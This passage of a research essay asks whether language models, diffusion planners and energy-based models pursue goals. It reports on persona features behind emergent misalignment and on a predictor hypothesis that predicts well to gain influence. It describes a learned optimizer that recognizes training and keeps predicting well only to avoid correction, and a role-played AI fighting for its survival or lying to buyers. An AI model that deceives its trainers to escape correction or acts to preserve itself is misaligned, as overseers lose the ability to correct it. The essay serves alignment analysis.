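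### When a model reads its own words as evidence

The ten sentences could also come from the model itself. If a perfect predictor writes forum posts from scratch, about 1% of them will be promotional, as on the real forum. The sentences it has already written narrow each post to one kind of author, but they don't make promoters more common on average. In Andreas's example, a model has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and happens to sample "sentient". To continue plausibly, it has to predict what else someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would say.

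Settling on an author is a mistake when the author would have known something the model doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, because the expert chose each box half the time. But every opened box in its data held the prize, so it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the correct probability is one half.

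To avoid this, the model has to treat its own choice as an intervention rather than an observation. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what happens next. The two ways of updating are

- observation: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take that action. The model can still learn from the results of its action, but not from having taken it.

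Ortega and colleagues showed the difference with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitated this expert for 20 rounds without being told that arm 1 was best. When it treated its own pulls as observations, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds in one run, pulled arm 2 in 14 of them in another, and happened to settle on arm 1 in a third. When it treated them as interventions, it was pulling arm 1 nearly every time by the end of all three runs.

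The first method can make the model more confident in an arm that gives no reward. Pulling arm 3 counts as 6 to 1 evidence that arm 3 is better than any given alternative, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. Getting no reward counts as only 3 to 1 evidence against arm 3, so an unrewarded pull doubles the odds in its favour.

In the forum example, suppose a person wrote the first five sentences and the model wrote the other five. A model that treats all ten as observations assigns a 91% probability to the author being a promoter. If it treated its own five as interventions, the probability would stay at 24%, which is the right estimate for the person who began the post. The model's text would still have to follow from the earlier sentences, but those sentences would no longer commit it to the promoter's aim.

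Ordinary next-token training teaches only the first method, since every word in the training text comes from its original source. Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching". The model acts, an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's choices. They say that learning the same thing from recordings alone is an open problem. They expect the error to be small when the rest of the context makes the hidden fact clear.

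### Characters in the activations

Large language models also represent characters in ways that affect what they write. Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features. The feature that most effectively pushed the original model towards misalignment responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Among prompts meant to bypass safety training, it responded most to those that tried to change the assistant's character. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature and interprets it as a simulated character rather than a single trait.

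*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after such fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Turning up single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering the misaligned models the other way brought their rates of misaligned answers almost back to the original level. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

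An inferred author could explain why the damage spreads so widely. If a villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to have written the harmful examples, fine-tuning can reduce the loss by raising the villain's probability, and a villain behaves badly on other subjects too. The steering results fit this explanation, but they don't prove that the network updates probabilities this way. Finding villain stories in web text also doesn't prove that training without them would prevent the problem.

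Researchers can also construct a persona vector without an autoencoder. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) did this for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. Another model rated answers from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the study kept pairs in which one answer scored at least 50 and the other less. The vector at each layer is

x = average over pairs of (P − N)

where P and N are the average activations for the more and less altruistic answers. The study concentrated on layer 20 of 28, where the effects were stable.

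Such a vector may not correspond to one well-defined character. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning the evidence doesn't determine which vector is the right one. The paper's own audit found that some behaviours appear as ordinary persona directions in one model but are entangled with safety training in another, and the usual method of comparing pairs fails to recover them there.

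### What a thousand agents have in common

porby's defence in the *FAQ* starts from the variety of agents in the training data. A predictor trained on a single chess player might take on that player's wish to win. If it also has to predict a player of antichess, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, the two have fewer preferences in common. With players of every game and skill level, then all human writing, computer programs and records of physical experiments, porby expects nothing to remain that all the sources want.

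Training also weakens an aim in contexts where it makes predictions worse. Suppose a chess player keeps her queen safe 99% of the time in a certain position, and a predictor that has learned some antichess predicts this only 89% of the time. When she keeps the queen safe, the predictor's loss is 0.12 instead of 0.01, so training weakens the influence of antichess in ordinary chess games. In antichess games the same tendency improves predictions, so training preserves it there. porby concludes that each aim becomes conditional on a context that calls for it.

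The argument is much stronger for rare aims than for common ones. An aim that most authors share adds little prediction error when the predictor carries it from one context to another. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* points out that most characters who say "I" in the training data are human, with human fears and an instinct for survival. A predictor with little information about who is speaking should therefore expect someone who wants to go on living. porby accepts that a predictor of all humans might end up with values that every human shares, and is fairly comfortable with that. But people who all want to survive can still disagree about what they may do to survive.

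Breadth also gives less protection as the context narrows the range of likely authors. porby says that a predictor trained to reproduce one specific person in all conditions would not be goal-agnostic, because people have preferences about the world. A long enough context can narrow a broad predictor in much the same way. By the tenth sentence of the forum post, the network's ability to predict a million other authors makes little practical difference.

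*Role-Play with Large Language Models* gives an example of a character with clearly goal-directed behaviour. Someone prompts a base model to play a dishonest car dealer. To play the part well, the model has to lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. The paper notes that a buyer who had sent real money to a real bank account would take little comfort from learning that the model was only playing a role. The paper raises the same concern about a model with internet access that plays an AI fighting for its survival, a familiar story in the training data.

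porby accepts that optimizing simulated characters strongly without great care would probably end badly. The defence depends on developers having little reason to do so, because a system pushed that hard would be difficult to direct and therefore not very useful. That is a prediction about developers, and nothing in the predictor guarantees it.

### A hypothesis that predicts in order to gain influence

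A predictor may assign some probability to a text having been written by a mattress promoter, who has no interest in the predictor. Paul Christiano has raised a stranger possibility, that one of the predictor's hypotheses might itself be a strategist that predicts well in order to gain influence over whoever uses its predictions.

His argument concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a 2020 essay by Mark Xu, observes that very short programs can describe whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells with a few simple rules, yet it produces complex patterns. Some of these universes would probably contain intelligent beings, who might work out that someone elsewhere is using the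 prior to make decisions. They could make their universe output correct predictions until an important moment, then change the output to influence the decision.

The strategist can't overtake the honest hypothesis by copying its predictions perfectly, because the evidence then favours neither. Their relative weight depends on their starting weights, and a program 20 bits shorter starts with about a million times the weight. The honest program has to describe our universe and where in it the data come from. The strategist's program only has to describe a simple universe and where to read the output, since its inhabitants can work out the rest. Nobody has calculated which program is shorter. The strategist would lose most of its weight once a prediction proved false, but by then a decision based on it might be irreversible.

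In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program couldn't run it or simulate anyone who did. A commenter replied that these beings would only need to understand the prior well enough to influence it, and that a problem often has both efficient and very inefficient solutions. Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of the malign prior argument, but explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) why he is now partly persuaded, though with many reservations. Solomonoff induction doesn't account for the fact that it is running on a computer in the world it predicts, and Wyeth thinks an attacker might exploit this.

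This may not apply to trained networks. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time are fixed, and doesn't search through programs of every length. A simulated universe with a history of intelligent life wouldn't fit in a forward pass. Christiano nevertheless argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes it generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse, and that this is a problem for alignment. *Proof idea* sketches how Bayesian learning on transformers might be equivalent to a form of Solomonoff induction limited to programs with bounded computation. A follow-up post aims to derive error bounds for such learning that would hold even when the data change over time. If this works, it will weaken the objection that the universal prior is irrelevant to networks, but the limit on computation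 will still exclude the simulated universes.

A strategist in a network would have to be something smaller, such as a learned optimizer that handles many of the predictions. In the most likely route, which porby describes, training produces a general-purpose optimizer whose target is easy to change, and the optimizer becomes capable enough to recognize that it is in training. Its target then switches from predicting well to something else, and it keeps predicting well only to avoid correction. porby doubts that training would tend to produce such an optimizer, that the switch could happen too fast for training to reverse, and that the optimizer would predict equally well if its task were more complicated. Until the optimizer could hide, training would also penalize any stray goal that worsened its predictions.

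Training would have no error to correct in a strategist that already predicted perfectly, so porby's case depends on such a strategist never arising. porby would like to see someone try to produce one in a small network, but isn't sure how to do it without contriving the result. A predictor with no aims of its own would also need features for villains to predict stories about them, so the persona studies don't settle whether one would arise.

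## Diffusion: generating a whole sequence at once

When an autoregressive model takes on an author's aim, it does so word by word, because each word it samples limits what can follow. A diffusion model drafts its whole output at once and revises it over several rounds. It might seem to make no decisions, because it never has to take one step before the next. Diffusion models that plan routes and chess moves are a good test of this idea.

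### Adding noise and removing it

Training takes some data, such as the coordinates of a robot's path, and adds random noise. If x₀ is a clean value, the noisy value is

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is random noise and a sets the noise level, from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network reads the noisy path and the noise level and estimates ε. Its loss is the squared error of the estimate. For example, if x₀ is 3, a is 0.64 and ε is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.1. Anyone who knew the noise could recover the original from (2.1 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 3.

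Many clean paths could have produced the same noisy one, so the network gets the lowest loss by estimating the average noise over all of them. Removing all the estimated noise at once would leave a blurred average of those paths. To generate a path, a program instead starts with pure noise, removes a little of the estimated noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise and runs the network again. After many rounds, a well-trained model should produce each kind of path about as often as it occurs in the data. An essay on ICLR Blogposts defines generative diffusion by this aim and allows conditioning as the only way to control the result.

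Words can't be slightly noisy in the way that coordinates can. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) recounts that after 2023 almost all new research on text switched to discrete diffusion, usually by hiding words instead of blurring them. LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters from *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), works this way. Training picks a random fraction m, hides that share of the tokens and asks the network to predict them from the rest. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) gives the loss as

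(1/m) × the sum over hidden tokens of −log(probability of the right token)

This is the same logarithmic loss that autoregressive models use, but the network can read the words on both sides of a gap. To write, LLaDA starts with every position hidden and fills them all in. As *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains, it can then hide its least confident guesses again and make another attempt. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", the rounds might go like this:

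| Round | Draft |
|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ rabbit |
| 2 | □ hunger □ □ a □ rabbit |
| 3 | His hunger was □ a starving rabbit |
| 4 | His hunger was like a starving rabbit |

Claude 3.5 Haiku had to represent the rhyming word "rabbit" internally while it wrote the earlier words in the line. A diffusion model can write the rhyming word first and then fit the rest of the line to it.

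### The claim that nothing is decided

Nobody seems to have published a careful argument that generating whole sequences rules out goals. The closest is a LessWrong post, *generative episodic objectives for safe ai*, which groups diffusion models with GPT-3 because both learn to produce outputs like their training data. It argues that such a model has no reason to care about anything after its current output. But that argument is about training and applies equally to models that write one word at a time.

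An argument that diffusion's generation method rules out goals would have to go something like this. An agent commits to one action, sees what happens and chooses the next, and its goal connects these choices. A diffusion model doesn't choose step by step. In each round it estimates the noise in the whole draft, treating the last step of a plan in the same way as the first. The finished samples follow the frequencies in the data, so a model trained on recordings of people wandering through a maze will produce more wandering.

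Diffusion models for text only partly generate the whole sequence at once. The network gives separate probabilities for each gap, so if two gaps could hold either "New York" or "Los Angeles", filling both in one round could produce "New Angeles". LLaDA avoids many such mistakes by keeping the words with the highest probability in each round and then predicting the rest to fit them. It therefore still fixes some words before others, although not from left to right.

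A commenter on the LessWrong post raised a different problem, that consequences much further in the future might shape a strong diffusion planner's present output, and that the planner might then pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. The person who replied had never heard of using diffusion for planning and asked for a reference.

### From noise to a route

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, built such a planner, called Diffuser. Each sample is a table with one column per time step, which contains the robot's state (such as its position) and its action. They gave up generating the steps in order because the right next step depends on where the plan has to end. Diffuser instead samples from

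p(plan) · h(plan)

scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here p is the distribution learned from recordings, and h favours plans with some desired property.

In a maze, h requires the plan to begin at the start and end at the goal. The program enforces this by overwriting the first and last positions after every round, and the network fills in the rest. Janner and colleagues trained the network on recordings of a controller travelling between random places, so nothing in the data distinguished the goal from other places.

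A plan might have five positions in a winding corridor, measured in metres along the corridor from the start, with the goal at 8. If the recordings show steady walking, each position usually lies halfway between its neighbours, so a simple denoiser could move it there. If we leave out the fresh noise, the draft changes as follows.

| Round | Start | Second | Third | Fourth | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
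| Noise | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 4 | 5.25 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 | 6 | 8 |
| After many | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The goal affects the fourth position in round 1, the third in round 2 and the second in round 3. By then the robot's first move depends on where it has to end up. If the goal were 8 metres in the other direction, the same procedure would end with a first move to −2.

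Diffuser works with two coordinates and a learned network, but the principle is similar. Each round corrects the draft using only nearby time steps, and many rounds produce a route that is consistent from end to end. No recording passes through a wall, so denoising also moves the draft out of walls. *HorizonFlow* (2026), which reran Diffuser on newer mazes, used 256 rounds.

This is outcome-steering, because the route changes with the starting point and still reaches the goal. The program revises a single draft until it fits, so it does not search in the sense of generating several routes and scoring them.

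Janner and colleagues tested Diffuser on three standard mazes, where a score of 100 matches a reference expert. Diffuser scored 119.5 on average, and the best of the other learning methods they tested scored 47.0. When they moved the goal at the start of each attempt, Diffuser scored 129.4 without retraining, and the other method fell to 16.9. A conventional planner that had the exact physics of the maze scored 21.5 with moving goals. In another test, they trained Diffuser only on straight paths, and it joined two of them into a V-shaped route that was not in the training data.

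### Steering towards reward

Some tasks have no fixed end point, such as making a simulated robot run well. For these, Janner and colleagues trained a second network, J, to predict a plan's total reward. If the denoiser's next draft would be centred on μ, guidance moves the centre to

μ + α · Σ · ∇J(μ)

The gradient ∇J points in the direction that increases predicted reward fastest, Σ is the variance of the fresh noise, and α sets the strength of the guidance. The robot carries out only the first action of the finished plan. Then the program observes the new state and plans again. So the robot still makes decisions one at a time, and if something knocks it off course, the next plan starts from wherever it ends up.

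Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, did without the reward network. They labelled each recording with the reward it earned, on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained a model called Decision Diffuser to denoise recordings both with and without their labels. To get a good plan, they ask for a reward of 1 and combine the two noise estimates:

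estimate without label + ω · (estimate with label − estimate without label)

Suppose the unlabelled estimate would move a point in the plan 1 centimetre to the left, and the labelled one would move it 3 centimetres. With ω = 0, the point moves 1 centimetre, as in an ordinary recording. With ω = 1 it moves 3, and with ω = 2 it moves 5, which exaggerates the difference between good recordings and ordinary ones. The label makes the output depend on what tends to succeed, as the heading that reports a refund does.

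Decision Diffuser generates only states, and a separate network infers the action that leads from each state to the next. Its average score on nine robot running datasets was 81.8, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser. Ajay and colleagues also trained it on block-stacking demonstrations that each satisfied one constraint, such as placing one block higher than another. When given several constraints at once, it succeeded 63.8% of the time.

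### Generating many plans and picking one

Newer systems have overtaken both. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out which design choices matter. Their best design, Diffusion Veteran, uses a transformer and plans in larger time steps. The table shows average scores on three groups of tasks and includes IQL, an older method that doesn't use diffusion, for comparison.

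| System | Simple mazes | Mazes with a four-legged robot | Robot arm in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 47.0 | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Diffuser | 119.5 | 13.3 | 54.1 |
| Decision Diffuser | not reported | 3.0 | 65.8 |
| Diffusion Veteran | 163.6 | 83.2 | 83.8 |

Diffusion Veteran draws many plans from the current state without steering the denoising. A separate network, called a critic, estimates the reward of each plan, and the program starts carrying out the one with the highest estimate. This did better overall than guidance, although guidance did slightly better in the kitchen. Lu and colleagues suggest that selection works well when the data contain many nearly perfect recordings, which was true of the maze data but not the kitchen data.

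Each plan is an unguided sample, but the system generates several plans, scores them and uses the scores to choose one. This is search, although it takes two networks and a short program. The claim that a diffusion model only draws samples could therefore be true of the planner network but not of the whole robot.

Improvements since then on the simple mazes have been small. *DPDP* (2026) scored 209.0 on the largest one, up from 203.1 for an improved version of Diffusion Veteran. Harder mazes leave more room for improvement. In the giant maze for a four-legged robot, the planner in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) succeeded in 69.2% of attempts, while three earlier diffusion methods succeeded in at most 0.2% when they used the robot's full state. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*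 (2026) reports that planners which stitch short segments together perform better than standard methods on mazes too large for any single recording to cover.

Methods without diffusion can also make progress on such mazes. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one that scored 76.2 on a giant-maze task where three systems that used diffusion to choose only the next action scored zero. But the same method scored zero on another task in that maze.

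### Predicting a chess game's future

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained DiffuSearch, a small chess network with 7 million parameters, on data in which the engine Stockfish chose the moves for both sides. DiffuSearch reads a position and then, over 20 rounds, fills in the next four moves and the positions between them. It plays the first of those moves and discards the rest.

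Ye and colleagues compared their diffusion model with versions of Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks, all trained on the same 100,000 games. They calculated the Elo ratings from a tournament among these models, so the ratings aren't comparable with those on Lichess.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next move | 1467 | 20.8% | 36.6% |
| Rates every legal move | 1521 | 24.3% | 39.8% |
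| Predicts the next move, with tree search | 1469 | 20.7% | 38.1% |
| DiffuSearch | 1995 | 58.5% | 48.7% |
| Stockfish 16 | 2689 | 99.1% | 100% |

DiffuSearch beat the tree search by more than 500 points, but the tree search was weak. It evaluated positions with a network that scored only 1078 without search, so looking further ahead hardly helped. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, trained on a hundred times as many games, solved far more puzzles than DiffuSearch without generating any future positions.

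However, generating the future in rounds clearly helped. DiffuSearch can still revise its first move based on a draft of the third. With 10,000 training games, it matched Stockfish's first move 41.3% of the time. An autoregressive network that wrote the same moves and positions in order matched it 27.4% of the time, and a network that produced the whole line in a single round matched it 20.6% of the time.

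One of Ye and colleagues' tests casts doubt on their description of this as implicit search. They replaced Stockfish's later moves in the training data with random legal moves and used the positions those moves led to. Accuracy on the first move fell only from 41.3% to 39.5%. When they randomized the positions too, it fell to 22.7%, about the same as for a network that predicted no future (22.1%). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning how moves change the board, whereas a search for the best line should depend much more on the quality of the later moves.

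### Diffusion language models in 2026

Text diffusion is now practical, but it hasn't replaced autoregressive generation. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), LLaDA was about as accurate as Llama 3 8B on 15 standard tasks. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces a better model of the same size and says that LLaDA remained behind other autoregressive models such as Qwen2.5. In *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Ant Group and several universities scaled the approach up to 100 billion parameters. Their follow-up, *LLaDA2.1* (2026), speeds up generation by editing tokens.

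Google presented an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. Willison's *Gemini Diffusion* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that such models can correct errors as they generate. In June 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma with public weights. Google claims the model writes four times as fast as a traditional language model (SiliconANGLE, *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model*, 2026). But Google rates its output below that of the standard Gemma 4 and still recommends the standard version for production (*Google launched the open-source model DiffusionGemma*, 2026).

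The start-up Inception sells a series of diffusion models called Mercury. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports that Mercury 2 scored 91 on AIME mathematics problems, compared with 78 for Gemini 3 Flash. On TAU, which tests agents that use tools, Mercury 2 scored 53 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 80. iXBT Live's *Inception представила Mercury 3* repeats the company's claim that its newest model outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on some tests and generates more than 1,000 tokens per second.

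Diffusion models do best on planning tasks in which the end constrains the beginning. According to the survey, LLaDA beat GPT-4 at completing a poem in reverse order. Working backwards should also help with path-star graphs, because a diffusion model could fill in the last steps first and leave the hard first step until only one answer fits.

Block diffusion still generates long outputs in order, one block of text after another, but it fills in each block in parallel (*Metacognitive Decoding*, 2026). NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* gives a block size of 256 tokens, so a 2,000-token answer takes eight blocks. Each finished block becomes context for the next, as each token does in an autoregressive model.

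### Diffusion models as agents

The evidence on diffusion models as agents is mixed. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested models such as LLaDA on simulated physical tasks and on calling software tools. The models often failed systematically, partly because they couldn't keep to the strict format that tool calls require. They did better in supporting roles, such as summarising an agent's memory or selecting tools.

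*DLLM Agent* (2026) fine-tuned a diffusion model and an autoregressive model on the same agent data. The diffusion agents repeated fewer reasoning steps, made fewer unnecessary tool calls, and were less likely to take detours. This extra training may explain why the two papers' results differ. If so, the earlier failures are weak evidence about what the architecture allows.

Some of these agents can also act before they finish reasoning. *Metacognitive Decoding* describes DLLM-Searcher, a search agent that fills in the tool call first so the tool can run while the model is still writing its reasoning. Someone reading the transcript from top to bottom could easily assume that the reasoning led to the call. An autoregressive model would at least have written the reasoning before the call, even if its answer was already fixed.

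### What remains without guidance

If the program fixed only Diffuser's starting position in the maze, the plans should lead to many different places, as the recorded paths do. This part of the claim holds. An unguided diffusion model reproduces the patterns in its training data, and generating the whole sequence at once doesn't give it a destination of its own.

Those patterns can include the goals of whoever produced the training data. Janner and colleagues also trained Diffuser on demonstrations in which a planning program stacked blocks. Without any guidance, it built towers, scoring 58.7 on a scale where 100 is a perfect stack. The V-shaped route also shows that a diffusion model can combine pieces of its training data into a plan that nobody demonstrated.

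A model that generates a whole sequence at once doesn't have to commit to the first step before working out the last. This makes it easier to coordinate a plan around an end state, whether that comes from the data, a reward network or a user. In Diffuser's maze, the same weights produce a direct route to a chosen spot if a program overwrites the last position in the plan with that spot, and aimless wandering if it doesn't.

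## Energy-based models: answering by minimisation

An energy-based model computes how good an output is, whereas Diffuser's denoising network improves a draft plan without doing so. The model gives every possible output a number, with lower meaning better, and a program then searches for an output with a low number. This search is literally optimization, so anyone who claims that such a system has no goals has to base that claim on what the number measures.

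### Walking downhill

An energy function E(x, y) takes an input x and a possible output y, and returns a number that is low when the two fit together. The corresponding probabilities are

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes them add up to one. Z is usually impossible to calculate, but Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that nobody needs it to compare two outputs for the same input. An output whose energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable.

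Let x be today's weather and y a guess at tomorrow's noon temperature. Suppose that for today's weather the energy is

E = ½ · (y − 20)²

The slope of this curve at y is y − 20. Gradient descent moves the guess against the slope, by an amount that depends on a step size η:

new y = y − η · (y − 20)

With a first guess of 12 degrees and η = 0.5, three steps give:

| Step | Guess | Slope | Energy |
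|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | −8 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | −4 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | −1 | 0.5 |

Further steps approach 20, the most probable temperature. To draw a sample instead, the program adds random noise of size √(2η) at every step. This method is called Langevin dynamics. If the noise in the first step happens to be −0.6, the guess moves to 15.4 instead of 16. The guess keeps moving, and if the steps are small enough, it visits each temperature roughly in proportion to its probability. Here it would spend about two thirds of its time between 19 and 21.

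This energy has a single valley. Many have several, and then the result of descent depends on where it starts.

A network could also have output 20 directly. Dai and Du show that any network that computes an answer f(x) in one pass can be described as minimising the squared distance between y and f(x). *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) shows that ordinary transformer layers that share some of their weights amount to energy-based updates. We therefore learn little about a system from the fact that it can be described as minimising an energy. We learn more if the program has to compute energies and reduce them to find the answer.

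### The slope that a diffusion model learns

Taking logarithms of the formula for p gives log p = −E − log Z. Since Z doesn't depend on y, the slope of log p is minus the slope of E. Statisticians call this slope the score, and a diffusion model learns it.

In the earlier denoising example, a clean value of 3 shrank to 2.4, and noise moved it to 2.1. If 3 were the only possible clean value, the noisy values would form a bell curve around 2.4 with a variance of 0.36, and their energy would be

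E = (x − 2.4)² / (2 × 0.36)

At 2.1 the slope is −0.3/0.36, or −0.83, so the score is 0.83. The network had to estimate the noise ε, which was −0.5. Dividing ε by the noise's scale, 0.6, and changing the sign also gives 0.83. Estimating the noise is therefore the same as estimating the downhill direction, with a different energy at each noise level. Guided denoising adds the slope of a second energy, which is low for plans with a high predicted reward.

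An energy-based model can rank its own finished outputs by comparing their energies. A diffusion model usually learns only the slope of the energy, which isn't enough to rank two outputs, so Diffusion Veteran needed a separate critic.

### Energy-Based Transformers

In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next token this way. The output y is a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and it starts out random. The transformer takes the text and the current y and returns an energy. A program then calculates how the energy would change with each part of y, adjusts y to lower the energy, and repeats the process.

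Training compares the last draft with the token that came next, using the usual logarithmic loss, and sets no target energy for any draft. It then adjusts the weights by backpropagating through the whole descent, so that later descents end closer to the right answer.

Gladstone and colleagues also varied the size and number of the steps at random during training, added noise, and started some descents from earlier drafts. On a test of matching brackets, extra steps then improved the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, by 7.2%. Also making several drafts and keeping the one with the lowest energy raised the improvement to 18.7%. With a fixed step size, extra steps made the perplexity 1.5% worse.

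Extra computation gave gains of up to 29% on text unlike the training data. An ordinary transformer can't improve its prediction of a single token by running longer. It could write a chain of thought, but the models in this comparison were too small to benefit from one. The energy-based model was slightly worse on its own training distribution (a perplexity of 33.4, compared with 31.4 for the ordinary transformer) but better on three of four other datasets.

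The largest of these models had 800 million parameters. They needed more compute to train and run than ordinary transformers, and they performed poorly on data that form many separate clusters. Their results improved faster with scale, and Gladstone and colleagues extrapolate from this to expect that they will overtake ordinary transformers at larger sizes.

In a successor, *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) moved the descent into the network's hidden state. They trained a model with 1.8 million parameters on variations of 1,000 sudoku puzzles. It solved 99.4% of hard test puzzles in a single attempt, and 99.9% when they ran it five times and kept the lowest-energy answer. It continued to improve when it ran for longer than it had in training.

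When Chen and colleagues replaced the descent with a directly learned update and kept the rest of the design, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 60.1%. The drop probably overstates how much the energy helps, because they had built the rest of the design around descent. Looped Flows, a looped model that doesn't compute an energy, scored 97.9% on the same benchmark. Energy-Based Reasoners have so far solved only structured puzzles, and whether they would scale to language is unknown.

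### A search for the right probabilities

An Energy-Based Transformer fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires an explicitly represented objective, better than any forward pass in the earlier sections. Its network outputs the objective as a number, and the code shows that the program uses this number to choose between drafts. Even a single run of gradient descent evaluates each draft and uses the result to make the next. By contrast, researchers had to patch and probe Leela's chess network to find signs of look-ahead.

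The fixed-compute argument doesn't apply either. *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the program can fix the number of steps in advance or stop early when some condition holds.

But the model is searching for the right probabilities. After "The cat sat on the", the best possible draft gives "mat" 70% and "floor" 30%, so a model with a perfect search would give the same output as a perfect ordinary predictor. It resembles the chess program that solves newspaper positions nobody will play, except that it searches for accurate probabilities rather than a win. Its internal search therefore doesn't imply that it steers outcomes.

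### Minimising a cost in order to act

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist of Meta's research group FAIR, wants machines to choose their actions by minimisation. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) describes a world model that predicts the result of an imagined sequence of actions. A task objective measures how far this result is from the goal, and a guardrail objective consists of "immutable" terms meant to ensure safety. The system searches for the sequence that minimises these objectives.

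LeCun (2024) says that such systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he adds that fine-tuning is how language models are made safe. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he considers it a flaw that language models use the same amount of computation for every response. It also reports his forecast that objective-driven systems, which don't exist yet, will be safe by construction, with a level of risk like that of aircraft.

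LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, which launched in January 2026. According to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, the lab is developing models that predict the effects of actions, for uses such as factory robots, self-driving cars and surgery. LeCun's design has a goal because its designers gave it one, and he doesn't claim that it has none. His case for safety depends on the guardrails.

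The start-up Logical Intelligence presents energy-based reasoning as a way to check what other systems do. Its *Kona 1.0* describes the model of the same name as "not a chatbot, assistant, or generator" and says that the model evaluates which actions are valid, safe and permissible before they happen. In January 2026 the company announced pilot projects in energy, manufacturing and semiconductors, and said that LeCun was joining its leadership. SpaceDaily quotes the chief executive, Eve Bodnia, as seeing "the first credible signs of AGI" in Kona.

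Logical Intelligence began its public demonstration with sudoku. Its *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) claims large advantages over language models on problems whose solutions must be verifiably accurate. Sudoku is a fair test of satisfying constraints but a weak test of controlling a power plant, because sudoku's rules are complete and filling in a square has no side effects.

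### Three energies

Dai and Du write that low energy can stand for plausible observations or for desirable outcomes. The mathematics is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, one can hold the input and output fixed, imagine the output having different effects, and ask whether its energy should change.

| What E measures | Output y | Lower energy means | Does E depend on the effects of y? |
|---|---|---|---|
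| Sentence plausibility | A continuation of a text | The author is more likely to have written it | No |
| Proof correctness | A proof | Fewer steps fail to follow | No |
| Predicted future cost | An action | The predicted future is better | Yes |

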